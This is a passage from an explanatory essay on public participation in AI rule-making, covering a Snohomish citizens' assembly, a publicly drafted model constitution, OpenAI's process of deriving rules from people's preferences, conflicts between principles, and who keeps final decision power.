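People agree on broad principles partly because these leave difficult choices open. Nearly everyone in Snohomish could support the rule that humans should always make the final decisions. A caseworker who approves a refusal every ten seconds would satisfy that rule, and so would one who spends six minutes on each file. Members disagreed when they discussed more precise rules. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%.

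Principles can also conflict. Under the public constitution, answers should be clear and concise, but should also give balanced information that reflects all sides. If an applicant asks a benefits chatbot whether an appeal is worthwhile, a concise answer may omit the risks, but presenting all sides may make the answer too long to be clear. Huang and colleagues left the model to handle such trade-offs, and acknowledge that these trade-offs need much more human input.

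The researchers also did not directly measure how well the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. The lower bias scores are consistent with the public's wishes, but they do not show that the model followed each principle.

OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, deriving general rules from people's reactions to specific responses. It met a similar problem, because several rules could explain why someone preferred one response to another. The company did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. An organisation could address both problems by drafting a rule, showing participants how the system behaves under it, and letting them revise the wording. A benefits agency could do this with a few dozen fictional applications before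 using a rule on real ones.

### Who keeps the final say

In all these projects, the organisation that asked the public kept the power to decide. Researchers chose which statements went into the public constitution, OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposed changes, and Snohomish's councillors could reject any recommendation.

Some of this control is justified. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation, which participants could not judge from single responses. Public support also would not justify an unlawful rule. But the same control makes participation-washing possible, which would be easier to detect if every proposal were published with a decision and a reason. Huang and colleagues released their participants' statements and votes, so outsiders can test whether a different cut-off or grouping would have produced a different constitution.

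Snohomish residents can also vote against councillors who ignore the assembly. People who use a company's chatbot have no vote over the chatbot's rules, and many live in countries whose governments have little influence over the company. Members of a permanent assembly could follow up on earlier recommendations for the public, whereas the Snohomish group finished its work before the council had decided on any of its recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the UK government establish a permanent assembly.
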